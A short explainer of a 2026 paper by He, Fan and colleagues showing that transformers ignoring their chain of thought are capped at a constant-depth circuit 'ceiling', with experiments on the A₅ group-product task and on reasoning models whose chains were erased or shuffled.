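*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) bounds the accuracy of a transformer that ignores the content of its chain of thought. One pass through a fixed number of layers is a constant-depth threshold circuit, so its accuracy can't exceed the best that any such circuit achieves, which the paper calls the task's ceiling. Replacing the chain with filler tokens or a restatement of the question limits any transformer to that ceiling, regardless of its training.

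He and colleagues tested transformers on products of n elements from a finite group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. For the 60-element group A₅, complexity theorists expect transformers that don't write out intermediate steps to do no better than guessing. Small transformers that wrote the running product at each step were perfect at every length from 8 to 128, but when the researchers erased this chain, accuracy fell to 1 in 60. Networks trained without a chain managed short inputs but failed on longer ones, and deeper networks failed at greater lengths. Only transformers that wrote a step for every element solved the task at all the tested lengths.

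Erasing the chain also lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 0.52 to 0.82 on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did.

Majority, parity and exact counting are all in TC0, so the theorem does not rule out answering them in one pass with 100 per cent accuracy. Transformers need a chain of thought for parity because training does not find a one-pass solution, even though one pass can compute it.
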